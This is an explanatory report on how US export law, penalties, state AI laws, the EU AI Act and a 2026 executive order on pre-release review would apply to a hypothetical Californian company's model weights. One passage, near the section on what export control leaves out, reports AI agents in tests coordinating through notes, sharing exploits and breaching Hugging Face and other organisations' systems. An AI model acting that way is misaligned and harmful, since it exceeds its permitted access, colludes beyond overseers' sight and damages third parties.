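A control like 4E091 would cover the model, because 3 × 10²⁶ operations is three times the old threshold. The company could still keep an encrypted backup in Frankfurt, since BIS has an exemption for encrypted storage much like the State Department's. To run the model there, the company would have to meet the security conditions of License Exception AIA. Its German and Singaporean customers could keep sending prompts, but only the German customers would have a chance of receiving the weights.

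The burden of a listing therefore depends heavily on the licence exceptions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes for it. BIS explains that no level of encryption is "unexportable" under License Exception ENC, which covers encryption. Most products can go to most destinations once the exporter has met the classification and reporting requirements. BIS could write an equally generous exception for model weights, or one so narrow that the company would be little better off than if its weights were classified as a munition.

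BIS could also send the company an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic, even if the weights were unlisted. The 120 engineers and the customers in both countries would then lose access the same evening, which is a tighter restriction than 4E091 imposed.

A theft would trigger fewer formal duties under the EAR than under the ITAR, because the EAR generally encourage companies to disclose violations but do not require it. Under a control like 4E091, however, a theft from Frankfurt might lead officials to find that the site had never met the exception's security conditions. The exception would then not have covered the company's original transfer of the weights, and that transfer would have been a violation.

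### Penalties

The Arms Export Control Act governs munitions, and ECRA governs dual-use items. The civil maximums in the table come from *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025) and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The criminal maximums come from Stony Brook University.

| | Munition | Dual-use item |
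|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty for each violation | Up to $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | Up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Criminal penalty for each wilful violation | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |

The government normally raises civil penalties every January to match inflation, but the 2025 amounts still apply. A government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*), so the White House budget office cancelled the adjustment in a memorandum by its director (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

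The maximums apply to each violation. If the company gave all 120 foreign engineers the weights without the necessary licences, and officials counted each engineer as one violation, the fixed maximums would total about $45 million for a dual-use item and $153 million for a munition.

The value of a transaction is harder to determine for weights than for machine parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures it using documents such as invoices and customs declarations. A contract to supply weights to a Singapore company for $50 million would permit a penalty of $100 million. But when a company copies weights to its own server in Frankfurt, there is no invoice, so officials would have to estimate their value, which could be very large for a leading model.

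Civil liability is strict, so the company would be liable even if it had merely misread an engineer's residency papers before giving him controlled weights. Criminal penalties require wilfulness, which for munitions is written into the Code of Federal Regulations. An is-informed letter makes it hard for a company to claim that it did not know about the requirement, which helps explain why Anthropic disabled its models before arguing about whether the letter was lawful.

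Officials can also deny a company its export privileges, as the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties* notes. This could hurt a laboratory that sends advanced chips to data centres abroad more than a fine would. A dual-use violation can also affect munitions exports because, under rules published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the State Department may not license munitions exports by anyone to whom BIS has denied export privileges.

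### Getting a judge to look

Congress has made both classifications difficult to challenge. As Karn found, judges cannot review a decision to put an item on the Munitions List. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people sue federal agencies for acting unreasonably or without proper explanation. The company could therefore lose even with good evidence that officials had misjudged its model.

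The company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside their statute. The constitutional argument would be most promising for the planned publication, if a court accepted that weights are speech. It would help little with the Frankfurt server or the paying customers. The company could also wait for BIS to bring a penalty case and then argue, for example, that access to a hosted model is not an export. But it would have to break the supposed rule first, and it would risk the penalties if its argument was wrong.

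### Whether BIS would notice

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover licensing, policy and enforcement for all dual-use trade, from machine tools to computer chips. Customs officers can open a crate of machine tools at a port, but they can't see encrypted weights being sent abroad from California.

Few companies can train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so BIS would know which ones to watch and could ask for their access logs. It would have much more trouble finding a small firm in Singapore that had received a copy and passed it on. BIS would depend heavily on tips and voluntary disclosures, and even the June order followed a report from a researcher at Amazon.

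### What export control leaves out

Officials can use an export licence to impose safety duties that help prevent a controlled item from reaching the wrong recipient. They can require a developer to protect its weights, screen its customers and keep records.

Export control alone does not require anyone to find out what a model can do. If the Californian company's model helped a man in Ohio break into a hospital's network in Michigan, nothing would have left the country and no foreigner would have received anything. The company would have had no duty under export law to test for that ability in advance, report the attack, or protect the hospital.

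An export licence for the weights would not have protected the victims of several incidents in 2026, because the danger came from how developers tested and supervised their own models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how software agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for each other in early May during tests of an unreleased model. They then shared partial exploits and divided up tasks, and the episode ended in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

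### State law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes some of the missing duties. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it covers the invented company's model. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

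SB 53 leaves developers a lot of freedom, because each writes its own plan and no official has to approve the model. Its reporting duty is also narrow, since the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole the weights from the Frankfurt server and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under this provision. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) likewise reported that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

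New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act exempts a developer for publishing its weights, so the company would still have to comply with both if it published its weights as planned.

These laws mainly address catastrophes. Everyday users get more protection from narrower laws, such as California's SB 243 on companion chatbots. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and to remind minors to take breaks, and it lets people sue.

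State duties could disappear if Congress overrides them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), discussing OpenAI's policy framework, describes a plan to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. The developer would follow one set of rules, though their strength would depend on how faithfully Congress copied the state laws.

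### The EU's two answers to publication

The company also comes under the EU's AI Act because it sells access in Germany. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Training the company's model took 30 times that many, so the company must test the model (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce its risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents to regulators.

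Regulators have been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. They can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The incident duty is a poor fit for the theft of bare weights. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, which are complete setups ready for use, and treats a model as one component of a system. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers does ask them to report such thefts, but a company can decline to sign it.

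Open release removes some duties under the AI Act, such as preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. After posting its weights, the company would still have to test the model and report incidents, although it could no longer see what most users were doing with it.

Under EU export law, by contrast, the dual-use regulation's public-domain exemption would free the posted weights from its controls on technology. The two laws are consistent because they have different purposes. Controlling the export of a file that anyone can download is nearly pointless, but testing a model before release is more important when the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

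| Rule | Capability tests | Incident reports | Effect of publishing the weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control | None | Only for certain unlawful transfers | Ends control under the EAR | In force |
| SB 53 | Developer publishes and follows its own plan | Yes, to the state | No exemption | In force |
| RAISE Act | Developer publishes and follows its own plan | Yes, to the state | No exemption | Starts in 2027 |
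| EU AI Act | Required for models with systemic risk | Yes, to regulators | No exemption if the model has systemic risk | In force |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary, for hacking ability | No public process | Open models reportedly exempt | Operating, but unpublished |

### The voluntary federal review

The last row of the table comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.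 The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but with substantial machinery behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review might miss dangers because developers can decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short. Since the tests measure only hacking ability, a model unusually good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered model.

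Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it private. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material need not be shared with everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The companies at the briefing could not photograph the final text, so they had to rely largely on memory.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report based on information from people briefed at the meeting, gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. A covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. The access limits would affect the Californian company's American engineers as well as its foreign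 ones. These measures might also improve safety by covering companies' internal use of unreleased models, which Nolan notes that earlier proposals often overlooked.

Open models, including American ones, are exempt, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, wrote that officials were considering whether to include them. For now, the Californian company would qualify for review because it is launching a closed model. If it published the weights on launch day instead, it would be exempt. Some developers of open models are unhappy with the exemption and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

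### Licensing under another name

Critics argue that the review is not voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases this claim mainly on what happened after the order against Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and its chief executive called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the Lawfare essay that called the framework de facto licensing, so the two are not independent. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, used almost the same words.

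The evidence does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. A company might reasonably delay a powerful hacking tool for two weeks because officials asked politely and it agreed with them. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its newest products in one evening, and Kessler later told Congress that other laboratories knew BIS had the power to do this. OpenAI could have concluded that it faced the same risk without any explicit threat.

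In one respect the arrangement is worse for a developer than formal licensing. An applicant for an export licence can read the regulations and knows which agency will decide, whereas the Californian company could not look up what makes a model a national security risk, and several agencies share the review. The executive order also gives the company no right it could enforce in court. Four days before the letter to Anthropic, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on executive discretion and sought to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts.

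By contrast, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, objects that the order lays the basis for a workable system but does not make it mandatory. The two criticisms are compatible, because a statute could require tests, publish the standard and let developers appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write a statute letting the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by a judge. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of evaluations, because the current arrangement relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies.

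The administration has so far preferred further voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the President on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord could improve practices inside those companies, but it does not give outsiders a standard they can enforce.

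The Californian company would probably submit its model. The review would take up to 30 days and cause some disruption to its staff. Refusing carries no stated penalty, but BIS could send the company a letter on launch day.
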